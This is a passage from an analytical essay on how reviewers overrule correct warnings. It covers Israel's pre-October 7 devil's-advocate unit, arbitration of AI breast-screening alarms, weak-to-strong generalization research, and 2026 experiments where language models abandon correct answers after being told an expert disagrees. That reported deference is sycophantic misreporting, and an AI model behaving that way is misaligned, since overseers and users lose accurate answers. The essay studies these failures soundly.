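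He had an obvious interest in showing he had given a warning. But if his account is accurate, his dissent reached much higher than Siman-Tov's or V's, and creating a route to the top was still not enough.

Several things probably limited the warning's effect. He argued that Hamas would "soon launch a confrontation with Israel" but, as far as the report shows, gave no date and did not predict an invasion. His reasons were diplomatic. He thought Hamas was worried by Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs that the Palestinian Authority, its political rival, was recovering. A reader could have accepted all of this and expected only another round of rocket fire.

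The unit also had little standing. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article, says it had shrunk to a handful of staff, and The Jerusalem Post calls it "small and almost powerless". It did not take part when the generals assessed the signs the night before the attack. A military source told Ilnai that there was "no devil's advocate on the call". The head of military intelligence was not on the call either, and people close to him say he would have called the activity a drill.

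The army has since decided to expand the unit to brigade size. The unit will check nearly all the work of the analysts and of Unit 8200, not just selected items. This could remove one weakness of a disagreement trigger, because the unit would also examine conclusions that nobody disputes. But even the army's inquiry, which recommended strengthening the unit, did not present it as a major solution. The inquiry put more emphasis on hiring people with broader education and keeping them long enough to remember earlier evidence. The Cipher Brief article recommends training every analyst to test competing explanations instead of relying on a few designated contrarians.

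### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments suggest another reason a devil's advocate may fail to persuade. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, describes two such experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In an experiment that began in 1998, people in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight ranges that ran from $1–$75,000 to more than $525,000. Every participant initially favored less than $150,000. The messages each participant read from the other three were prewritten. In these messages, two members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high award, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

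Afterward the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Being asked to consider an objection seems to have helped them convince themselves they were right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when the group knows she believes the argument. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every version. In one version she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned argument, was known to disagree with it, or whose own view the group did not know.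 The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. They report that sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three forms of devil's advocacy, which did not differ significantly from one another.

Like the devil's advocate who believed the argument, the head of Israel's unit seems to have meant what he wrote, but everyone knew his job was to disagree.

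*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations. They worked in groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or were split two to one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their existing preference.

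These experiments measured how people thought, searched for information and generated ideas, not whether a group recognized a correct warning. Nemeth argues that sincere dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, which is a reason to let people hear an objection before anyone knows whether it is right. But sincerity can also make a mistaken argument more persuasive, and the members of Team B believed what they wrote.

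Nobody in these studies argued with a machine, so applying the findings to AI takes some guesswork. An overseer might ask a second model to argue against the experts to make reviewers think harder. Reviewers who know about the instruction may discount the argument, just as the participants discounted the devil's advocate. They may respond better to a model that reached a divergent answer while trying to solve the problem, provided they know nobody told it to disagree. But if reviewers regard everything a model writes as role-play, they may discount that answer too.

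## What happened when human readers arbitrated AI cancer alarms

Breast screening avoids the main weakness of the intelligence cases because researchers can trace the outcome of every alarm, not only the famous ones. In most European programs, two readers, usually radiologists, each examine a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to *recall* her for further tests. If they disagree, a panel arbitrates. Several programs have tried replacing one reader with an AI system or adding the AI as a third reader. Panels must then decide whether to act on alarms that only the AI raised.

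Later diagnoses show whether the AI or the human readers were right. An *interval cancer* is diagnosed from symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next screening. A *next-round cancer* is found at the next routine screening. If an AI system flagged the earlier mammogram of a woman in either group, it may have correctly detected a cancer that the human readers missed.

Finding out whether a rejected AI alarm was correct takes years. Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* that Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues studied 42,236 screening examinations and pointed out that some AI alarms look false at first only because no human reader agreed with them. A study that ended with the human readers' verdict would count those alarms as the AI's mistakes.

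### Two London screening centers

The most direct test so far is *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used old mammograms, most of them from 2016, of 50,000 women from two National Health Service centers in London. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the AI could not process, for instance because of breast implants, and 44 whose records were incomplete or contradictory. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, a period long enough to include the next round of screening, which Britain offers every three years.

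The researchers compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used the original decisions of two human readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with an AI system's. Google made the system and employs several of the study's authors. When a center's rules called for arbitration, two readers took a fresh look at the case and agreed on a decision. Twenty-two readers, working in changing pairs, made 8,732 such decisions.

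Each pair first looked at the mammogram and any from the previous screening. They then saw the human readers' notes and, in the AI arm, boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The AI gave no reasons and no score for how suspicious an area was.

The table shows the percentage of each cancer group that each arm flagged before and after arbitration. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts. The last row gives *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom the arm would not recall.

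| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity (44,879 women without cancer) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% in the top row is true by definition, since these are the cancers the original readers caught. The rows for interval and next-round cancers matter more here because the original screening missed those cancers. With the AI's help, the first reader flagged about a third of them, roughly twice as many as two human readers had. Arbitration then removed most of that advantage.

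In the AI arm, arbitration avoided about 3,900 false recalls but also removed the flag from about 117 women with cancer. In the human arm, it avoided about 2,300 false recalls and removed the flag from about 56 women with cancer. For each woman with cancer whose flag it removed, arbitration avoided 33 false recalls in the AI arm and 42 in the human arm. The AI arm had 70 more cancers flagged than the human arm before arbitration and nine more after it.

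A companion study shows that testing an AI without the people who review its alarms can be misleading. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the same system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They calculated that using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% before arbitration. When Warren and colleagues included real arbitrators, the AI arm detected 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the human arm 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

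The 117 cancers are a loss only by comparison with a program that recalls every woman flagged by either the reader or the AI, and no program in the study did that. Compared with two human readers and the usual arbitration, the AI arm found slightly more cancers, made slightly fewer false recalls, and took an estimated 40% less reading time, even though arbitrations rose by half. A manager choosing between the two arms could reasonably prefer the AI arm without ever learning that the AI had flagged another hundred or so cancers.

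Not all 117 women would have received an earlier diagnosis if the arbitrators had recalled them. Some tumors may have been too small in 2016 for further tests to confirm. The original screening had already caught 24 of the 117 cancers, which the study's arbitrators would have dismissed. In the human arm, they would have dismissed 26 such cancers, so they were about as likely to dismiss an already detected cancer in either arm.

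Arbitration could not catch cancers that nobody flagged. The AI arm had about 250 of these, more than twice as many as the arbitrators overruled. Many were probably invisible at the time. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing that each woman had developed the disease, and still judged 19 of the images to be truly negative.

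The two London centers also had different rules. The first arbitrated only disagreements, so a woman whom both the reader and the AI flagged went straight to further tests. The second arbitrated every case that either of them had flagged. After arbitration, the AI arm detected 50.1% of all cancers at the first center, with a specificity of 97.0%, and 48.4% at the second, with a specificity of 96.6%. Reviewing the cases that the reader and the AI had both flagged therefore made little visible difference, but neither center reviewed the mammograms that the reader and the AI had both passed as clear, where the shared errors were.

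### Why the arbitrators overruled correct alarms

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 lost cancers: 28 interval cancers, 52 next-round cancers, and 13 that the original screening had found. By subtraction, only the human reader had flagged the other 24.

Whether the arbitrators were to blame depends partly on whether the AI had marked the cancer itself, because it could flag a woman who had cancer while marking a harmless spot. Specialists who took no part in the arbitration had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those cases, the AI had not marked it correctly. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked the cancer and other areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another.

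So in 43% of these cases, arbitrators who found nothing wrong inside the AI's box were correct about that area. A recall might still have led doctors to the real tumor, but the arbitrators had no good reason to expect that. The 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer are the clearest examples of arbitrators rejecting a correct warning.

Extra boxes may have made the arbitrators trust the AI less. The overruled alarms had an average of 1.27 false boxes per woman, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, also played a part. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one available, compared with about half of all those whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm, and the arbitrators often reported that it had changed their decision. A reader may sensibly conclude that a suspicious area is harmless if it looked the same three years earlier,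 but a slow-growing cancer can also change little in that time. The arbitrators had relevant evidence that the AI lacked, as defenders of human review hope, but it sometimes led them to the wrong answer.

The arbitrators did not trust the system much, and only one of the 22 had used AI for this work before. In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" its information, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve considered it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (specks of calcium that are usually harmless), and twelve did so for cases with earlier images.

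Among interval and next-round cancers, the arbitrators kept 21 of the 51 flags in the human arm (41%) but only 31 of the 124 in the AI arm (25%), which could reflect bias against the AI. Leaving out the 36 alarms that pointed to the wrong place would raise the AI arm's figure to roughly 35% and close much of the gap, though the human flags might need a similar correction and the numbers are small. The AI arm also includes flags from the first human reader, who may have seen more obvious signs than the AI did on its own. Because the study couldn't hide which flags came from the AI, it can't separate distrust of the AI from doubt about what it had marked.

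The arbitrators' skepticism was usually justified. They considered 3,124 AI alarms about women who did not have cancer and overruled 2,307 of them. They also overruled 93 alarms about women who did have cancer, so 3.9% of the 2,400 dismissed alarms were followed by a diagnosis within 39 months. The rate was 1.6% among all the women in the study and 20% among those the AI arm recalled after arbitration. The arbitrators had separated the alarms fairly well, but a woman whose alarm they dismissed was still more than twice as likely as an average participant to have cancer. If the AI correctly marked at least one cancer in the same proportion of all 93 cases as in the 84, about 2.2% of the dismissed alarms marked a real tumor.

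These arbitrators also worked under artificial conditions, reading old images outside their normal hours, with no patient's care depending on the result. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a new trial in routine screening, where decisions will affect patients' care. The trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader.

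### Fewer recalls for AI alarms in Sweden

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested how a panel of radiologists treated AI alarms in live screening. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues published the analysis in *Radiology* in March 2025, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the figures. Two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. The panel discussed the 5,480 women flagged by at least one of the three and recalled 1,348.

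The last column of the table multiplies the other two to give the number of cancers found for every 1,000 women flagged.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
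| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women flagged by the AI alone about a third as often as women flagged by a single radiologist, yet those it recalled were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The panel also seems to have trusted agreement between the two radiologists too much. When both flagged a mammogram that the AI had not flagged, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer.

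In the table, the panel recalled few of the AI's cases, and a high share of those few had cancer. This would happen if the panel demanded much stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague, so it may have dismissed some correct alarms. Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists relied on the AI differently than on their colleagues, and that this may have hidden part of the AI's potential benefit.

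But the same pattern could arise if the panel treated everyone alike. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 women. In 46 of them, a radiologist can see something worrying once the AI has pointed it out, and 10 of those 46 turn out to have cancer. In the other 954 there is nothing to see, and perhaps three have cancer, fewer than in an ordinary group of that size. A panel that recalled only the 46 would have made excellent decisions, but if 50 of the other 954 had cancer, the same decisions would have been terrible. The table would look the same in both cases, because it gives the cancer rate only for women the panel recalled.

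The researchers acknowledge that a low recall rate might reflect signs that were less obvious to a radiologist rather than distrust of the AI. They planned to count interval cancers among the women who were not recalled, which would help settle the question, but they do not appear to have published the result by early December 2026.

The London study gives a rough idea of what they might find. In that study, 3.9% of the AI alarms that arbitrators dismissed preceded a cancer diagnosis, or about 2.2% after allowing for wrongly placed boxes. The Swedish panel was willing to recall women flagged by one radiologist even though only 3.4% of them had cancer. If the dismissed Swedish alarms resembled the London ones, many would have carried a risk close to that of the radiologist's flags. The countries, AI systems and lengths of follow-up differ too much for a firmer comparison.

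German evidence suggests the opposite. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) sent AI alarms to a panel at a screening unit that examined 15,356 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the panel discussed every case that a radiologist or the AI had flagged. In 861 of the panel's 2,264 cases, only the AI had flagged the mammogram. The panel recalled 149 of those women, and ten of the women recalled had cancer.

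This panel recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, nearly four times the Swedish share. Yet it found about 12 cancers per 1,000 AI-only alarms, only slightly more than the 10 in Sweden. One would expect this if most of the alarms that the Swedish panel dismissed were false. The comparison proves little, because it involves only ten cancers and a different AI system, but it weakens the case that the Swedish panel was too skeptical. Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women long enough to count interval cancers either.

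The kind of cancer matters as well as the number. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in this German study were of a type that usually grows slowly. Lehnen and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, in which finding a tumor that would never have caused harm exposes a woman to treatment she didn't need. In the British data, by contrast, Kelly and colleagues classed 215 of the 231 extra cancers flagged with the AI's help as high-risk, a category that included every invasive cancer.

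### The German safety net

In PRAIM, a much larger German study, AI alarms prompted radiologists to reconsider mammograms they had just passed as clear. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used AI-supported viewing software from Vara, a company that employs some of the authors.

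With the software's safety net, the radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing any AI mark. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed where to look. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert. If the radiologist accepted it, the case went to a panel, which decided whether to recall the woman.

| Stage | Number of examinations |
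|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Panel recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. A second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught a few, but the study's overall result suggests that 204 is about right. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference that would amount to about 260 cancers in a group of this size.

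The German reviewers were skeptical of the alerts. Radiologists rejected 52% of them immediately, and the panels recalled only half of the women whose alerts the radiologists had accepted, so 24% of the alerts led to a recall. Why did this review keep warnings from being lost when the London arbitrators seemed to suppress them?

Much of the difference comes from what would have happened without the review. A safety-net alert appeared only after the radiologist had passed the mammogram as clear, so any alert that the review upheld was a gain. The London figures start from all the cases that either the reader or the AI had flagged, so arbitration could only remove flags. If Eisemann and colleagues had started from all 2,233 alerts and followed the women for three years, they would probably have found some losses too.

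The AI's role also differed, as it supported two radiologists in Germany but replaced one of the two in London. The AI arm in London therefore gained the cancers that only the AI noticed but lost those that only the second reader would have noticed.

The German alerts were also more selective. The safety net's threshold was set to flag about 1.5% of mammograms, whereas the London system flagged roughly 7% of women without cancer. About one German alert in 11 ended in a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists had good reason to look again. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the AI made no confident prediction.

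An AI system that flags only the cases it is most confident about leaves most of the missed cancers unflagged, though reviewers may trust it more. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* calculates how many interval cancers a safety net could catch at different thresholds. Flagging the most suspicious 1% of mammograms would include 8.1% of interval cancers, and flagging 2% would include 14.6%. To include 38.2%, the system would have to flag 10% of mammograms, which would give reviewers far more false alarms to check.

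Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts rejected in PRAIM were correct. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate these cases after two to three years of follow-up. Some of the 204 cancers that the safety net caught may not have needed to be detected, because 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which sometimes never become dangerous.

The radiologists also chose when to use the AI software, and some preferred it for mammograms it had already labeled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, and their result held up under several other methods. But Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that the larger and more precise gains in detection come from studies without random assignment, as one would expect if differences between the groups caused part of the effect.

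MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, has followed its participants for two years. Its AI sent high-risk mammograms to two readers and low-risk ones to one, and marked suspicious areas for them as they read. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group. The difference of 11 could easily be chance, but its direction is encouraging, because fewer interval cancers would mean that radiologists had acted on some correct alarms in time to matter. The trial didn't isolate cases where a radiologist and the AI disagreed, so it can't show how many other correct alarms the radiologists dismissed.

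### How far mammograms resemble open-ended claims

The London arbitrators doubted the AI's alarms because they saw nothing suspicious in the box, or because they knew the system overcalled calcifications. The alarms didn't challenge a belief held by the whole field, since everyone in breast screening accepts that any particular woman may have cancer. Israeli officers, by contrast, believed that Hamas could not invade. Experts have more reasons to doubt a warning when they consider the danger impossible, so they may overrule correct warnings of that kind more often than the arbitrators overruled correct cancer alarms.

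Open-ended warnings from a language model could be easier to accept, because the model can set out its evidence and answer questions. The London arbitrators received a box with no explanation, and Warren and colleagues suspect that they often couldn't see why the AI had recommended a recall. How much explanations help depends on whether reviewers can tell good ones from bad ones, since a model can also argue convincingly for a false alarm.

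Screening also gives people a chance to learn how far to trust the system. It raises thousands of alarms, all about the same question, and the base rate is known. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers how the AI's past predictions turned out, so that they learn when to rely on it. An organization that receives one warning of an unfamiliar danger has no such record for that kind of warning, and if it dismisses the warning, it may never find out whether that was right.

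Radiologists can also order another test. Several of the studies above asked people to re-examine an image that others had already passed, and a second look tends to have the same limits as the first. The ScreenTrustMRI trial instead gave MRI scans to women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI system rated as high-risk. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of what the trial called "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the MRI. The scan let doctors investigate the AI's warning without first having to find what had triggered it on the mammogram. Many open-ended claims have no equivalent test, or only one that takes years.

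The AI systems in these studies could usefully contradict radiologists partly because their developers had not relied only on radiologists' opinions. Eisemann and colleagues report that the labels used to train Vara's models came from biopsies as well as radiologists' reports and markings, and that later screenings confirmed which mammograms were normal. A cancer that every reader had missed could therefore still be labeled as cancer in the training data. For many questions that people ask AI systems, developers have only expert opinion to use as labels, with no equivalent of a biopsy or later screening to check it.

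## How training on expert agreement removes dissent before any review

When developers have only expert opinion to use as labels, a correct warning that the experts reject counts as a mistake during training. The model then learns not to give such warnings, so reviewers never get to assess them.

Suppose a model's evidence implies a 95% chance that a danger is real, but also a 90% chance that experts will deny it. If developers score the model against the truth, answering "danger" earns 0.95 points on average and "no danger" earns 0.05. If they score it against the experts, "danger" earns 0.10 and "no danger" earns 0.90. Training moves a model toward the answers that score best, so the second scheme teaches it to predict what experts will say. Developers may not notice, because on most questions the experts are right and both schemes reward the same answer.

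The same thing can happen after deployment if an organization reuses its review log as training data. In the earlier example with 1,100 outputs, reviewers rejected 81 warnings, 24 of which were correct. Training on those verdicts would correct 57 errors and teach the model 24 new ones. The model would then trigger fewer reviews, which a manager could easily mistake for progress.

### A strong student with a weak supervisor

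This loss is hard to measure when a model's answers are better than any person's, because nobody has the right answers to compare them with. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI got around this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a small AI model in place of the human experts.

The researchers first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task. It then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do. The tasks were answering 22 sets of language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer.

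Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. A student that agreed with its supervisor on every question would make the same mistakes and also score 60%, so it would recover none of the gap, however much it had known before training.

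The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores complementary knowledge as an explanation, meaning that the student and the supervisor know different things. This could explain how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%.

But the students also copied the supervisor's mistakes. With plain fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, here on the supervisor's labels alone), their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if they repeated some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked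 would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that developers should not train a strong model too long on weak labels.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by changing the *loss*, the number that training minimizes. Normally, the loss grows as the student's answers move away from the supervisor's labels. They added a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases their answers matched the truth more often than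 the labels they had trained on.

The added term doesn't always help. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, and it can reinforce mistakes the student is confident about. On the ChatGPT task, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap, and none of the methods came close to closing it.

A model may also copy human experts' errors more readily than a small model's. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, perhaps because one model's errors are hard for another to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, which could make human errors easier to copy.

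### When disagreement guarantees improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can improve on its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth, and disagreement as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under their conditions:

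student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement that remains after training is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The theorem assumes that the set of models that training can produce is convex, meaning that a blend of any two models in the set is also in the set. This holds, for example, if developers train only the last linear layer of a neural network. The theorem also assumes that the set contains a model that gives the true answers, and that training finds the model in the set closest to the supervisor's labels.

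The proof is geometric. The set can be pictured as a region that contains the truth. The supervisor is a point outside the region, and the student is the point inside it nearest to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth form an angle. If that angle were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student toward the truth would stay inside the region and end closer to the supervisor. But the student is already the nearest point, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth. In the example, 0.30 is at least the student's error plus 0.12.

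So the student loses the part of the supervisor's error that no available model can reproduce, and may keep the rest. A model flexible enough to reproduce all the experts' mistakes could finish training in full agreement with them, and the theorem would then not guarantee any improvement.

Arbitrary disagreement brings no such gain. Suppose a developer adds random noise with an average square of 0.12 to the supervisor's predictions. The disagreement is again 0.12, but the error rises to 0.42 because the noise is unrelated to the supervisor's mistakes and adds to them. The theorem covers only the disagreement left after training has matched the labels as closely as it can, so it gives developers no reason to reward a model for contradicting experts.

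*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to more realistic training. It covers a broad family of losses, including cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification tasks such as deciding whether a danger is present. However, its guarantee requires training to measure the gap between student and supervisor in the opposite direction from usual, which can give different results.

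*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumptions that the set is convex and contains the truth. Its inequality holds on average over the randomness in training, but it adds a leftover term to the limit on the student's error. If that term were 0.15 in the example, the limit would be 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.33, which is worse than the supervisor's error. Disagreement would then no longer guarantee that the student does better than the supervisor, although it still might.

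Consulting more experts doesn't necessarily help. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn from several supervisors at once. Comparing the supervisors reveals how their errors differ, but not an error they all share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which every supervisor and every student gives identical answers, yet training on the first supervisor helps in one and does harm in the other. Distinguishing the two requires correct labels from another source. In breast screening, biopsies provide such labels, and Li and Cai find that the number required doesn't have to grow with the size of the student.

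### Models told that experts disagree

People also tell models what experts think after training is over. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether this makes models give up correct answers.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with a passage of evidence. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it to reconsider under three conditions. In one, they only asked it to reflect. In the other two, they told it that "another assistant" or an assistant specialized in the field disagreed, but gave no reasons for the disagreement.

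When the specialist disagreed, all five models became less accurate, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers, compared with 10.0% when the other assistant was anonymous. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with the specialist label than without it, and most of its loss came from the disagreement itself.

Models can lose accuracy this way even if they change wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If it changes 10% of its right answers, it loses 90 correct answers and must correct 90 of its 100 wrong ones to break even. In general, to gain accuracy, a model with accuracy *a* must change wrong answers more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as often as right ones. Four newer models took a smaller version of the test with slightly different prompts. Of all nine models, only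 Claude Opus 4.8 met this standard, and it hardly ever changed its answer. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 percentage points.

A unanimous group of experts more closely resembles an expert consensus. Bajaj and Tiganj's *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested four models by telling them that one to nine people or AI models had all given the same answer, which was wrong half the time. On reading comprehension, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time and nine wrong AI models 16.0% of the time. Without seeing anyone else's answer, they would have been wrong about 11% of the time.

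Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found a larger effect on multiple-choice questions in five languages. Models changed 41.1% of their previously correct answers to a wrong option X after reading "A subject expert chose option X", but only 12.5% after reading "Most people who saw this question chose option X". The rate for the expert claim ranged from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model.

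A model that has learned not to flatter its users may still defer to experts. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports that attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" reversed 45% to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In three models whose internal workings could be edited, suppressing the activity associated with trusting a source greatly reduced agreement with wrong sources but had much less effect on agreement with wrong users.

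Models seem much less likely to give in when they can check the answer themselves. For *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had users push a wrong answer three times in a row. On difficult logic puzzles, eight models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't reliably solve the puzzle, but only 3.5% of the time when they could. Two of the models repeated the test at their highest reasoning settings, and neither gave in on any puzzle. Most of the experiments with expert opinions made models answer immediately, so they may overstate how often a model would defer after working through the evidence.

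This is encouraging for warnings that a model can verify by reasoning, such as those about a flaw in a proof, but less so for warnings based on incomplete evidence about the world, which reasoning alone may not settle.

Making a model firmer can also make it reject correct advice. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, showed one model its own earlier reasoning before giving it someone else's answer. This helped the model keep correct answers when the advice was wrong, but correct advice then fixed only 23% of its wrong answers, down from 80%. Tang and Lin instead told models to change an answer only if the evidence supported the change. Across three models, the number of correct answers they abandoned fell from 171 to 76, though the instruction helped less when the opposing assistant also gave an argument.

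None of these experiments showed that training on expert agreement caused the deference. The models could not have known that the researchers had invented the expert's opinion, and trusting a real expert is often sensible. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training on human ratings amplifies agreement if the ratings favor it. That makes the link plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for matching experts.

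### False claims that agreement removes

Defenders of training on expert opinion can reply that it removes many more false claims than true ones, which is correct for a model that is less accurate than the experts. If training made the 80% accurate model in the earlier table match the experts perfectly, the model would correct 180 errors and lose 80 correct answers, raising its accuracy to the experts' 90%.

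The experiments on deference also show benefits. In Ravikiran and Vohra's study, models were right 49.9% of the time when an irrelevant sentence replaced the expert's choice. Their accuracy rose to 84.9% when the expert was right and fell to 30.0% when the expert was wrong. By these figures, hearing from an expert improves a model's average accuracy if the expert is right more than about 36% of the time.

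*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found that a source's rank strengthens both the benefit of a correct endorsement and the harm of a wrong one. One small reasoning model answered 54% of a set of medical questions correctly. An endorsement from a board-certified physician raised this by 38 points when the physician was right and lowered it by 36 when the physician was wrong. The endorsement also made the model more confident in its wrong answers, so an overseer who looked for signs of doubt would be less likely to catch them.

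Training a model to agree perfectly with experts limits it to what they know. If the experts are right 90% of the time, a model that was right 99% of the time would fall to 90%. The case for training on expert opinion is therefore strongest in fields where models are still learning what specialists already know, and weakest where people want warnings about problems the specialists have missed.

Average accuracy can also hide the loss of correct novel warnings, because these are rare. Training leaves less of a trace than review does. An organization can keep a correct warning that a reviewer rejected and reconsider it later, as investigators did with the dissents in the Iraq Estimate, but it can't reconsider a warning that the model never gave.

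### Choosing what to review is different from penalizing disagreement

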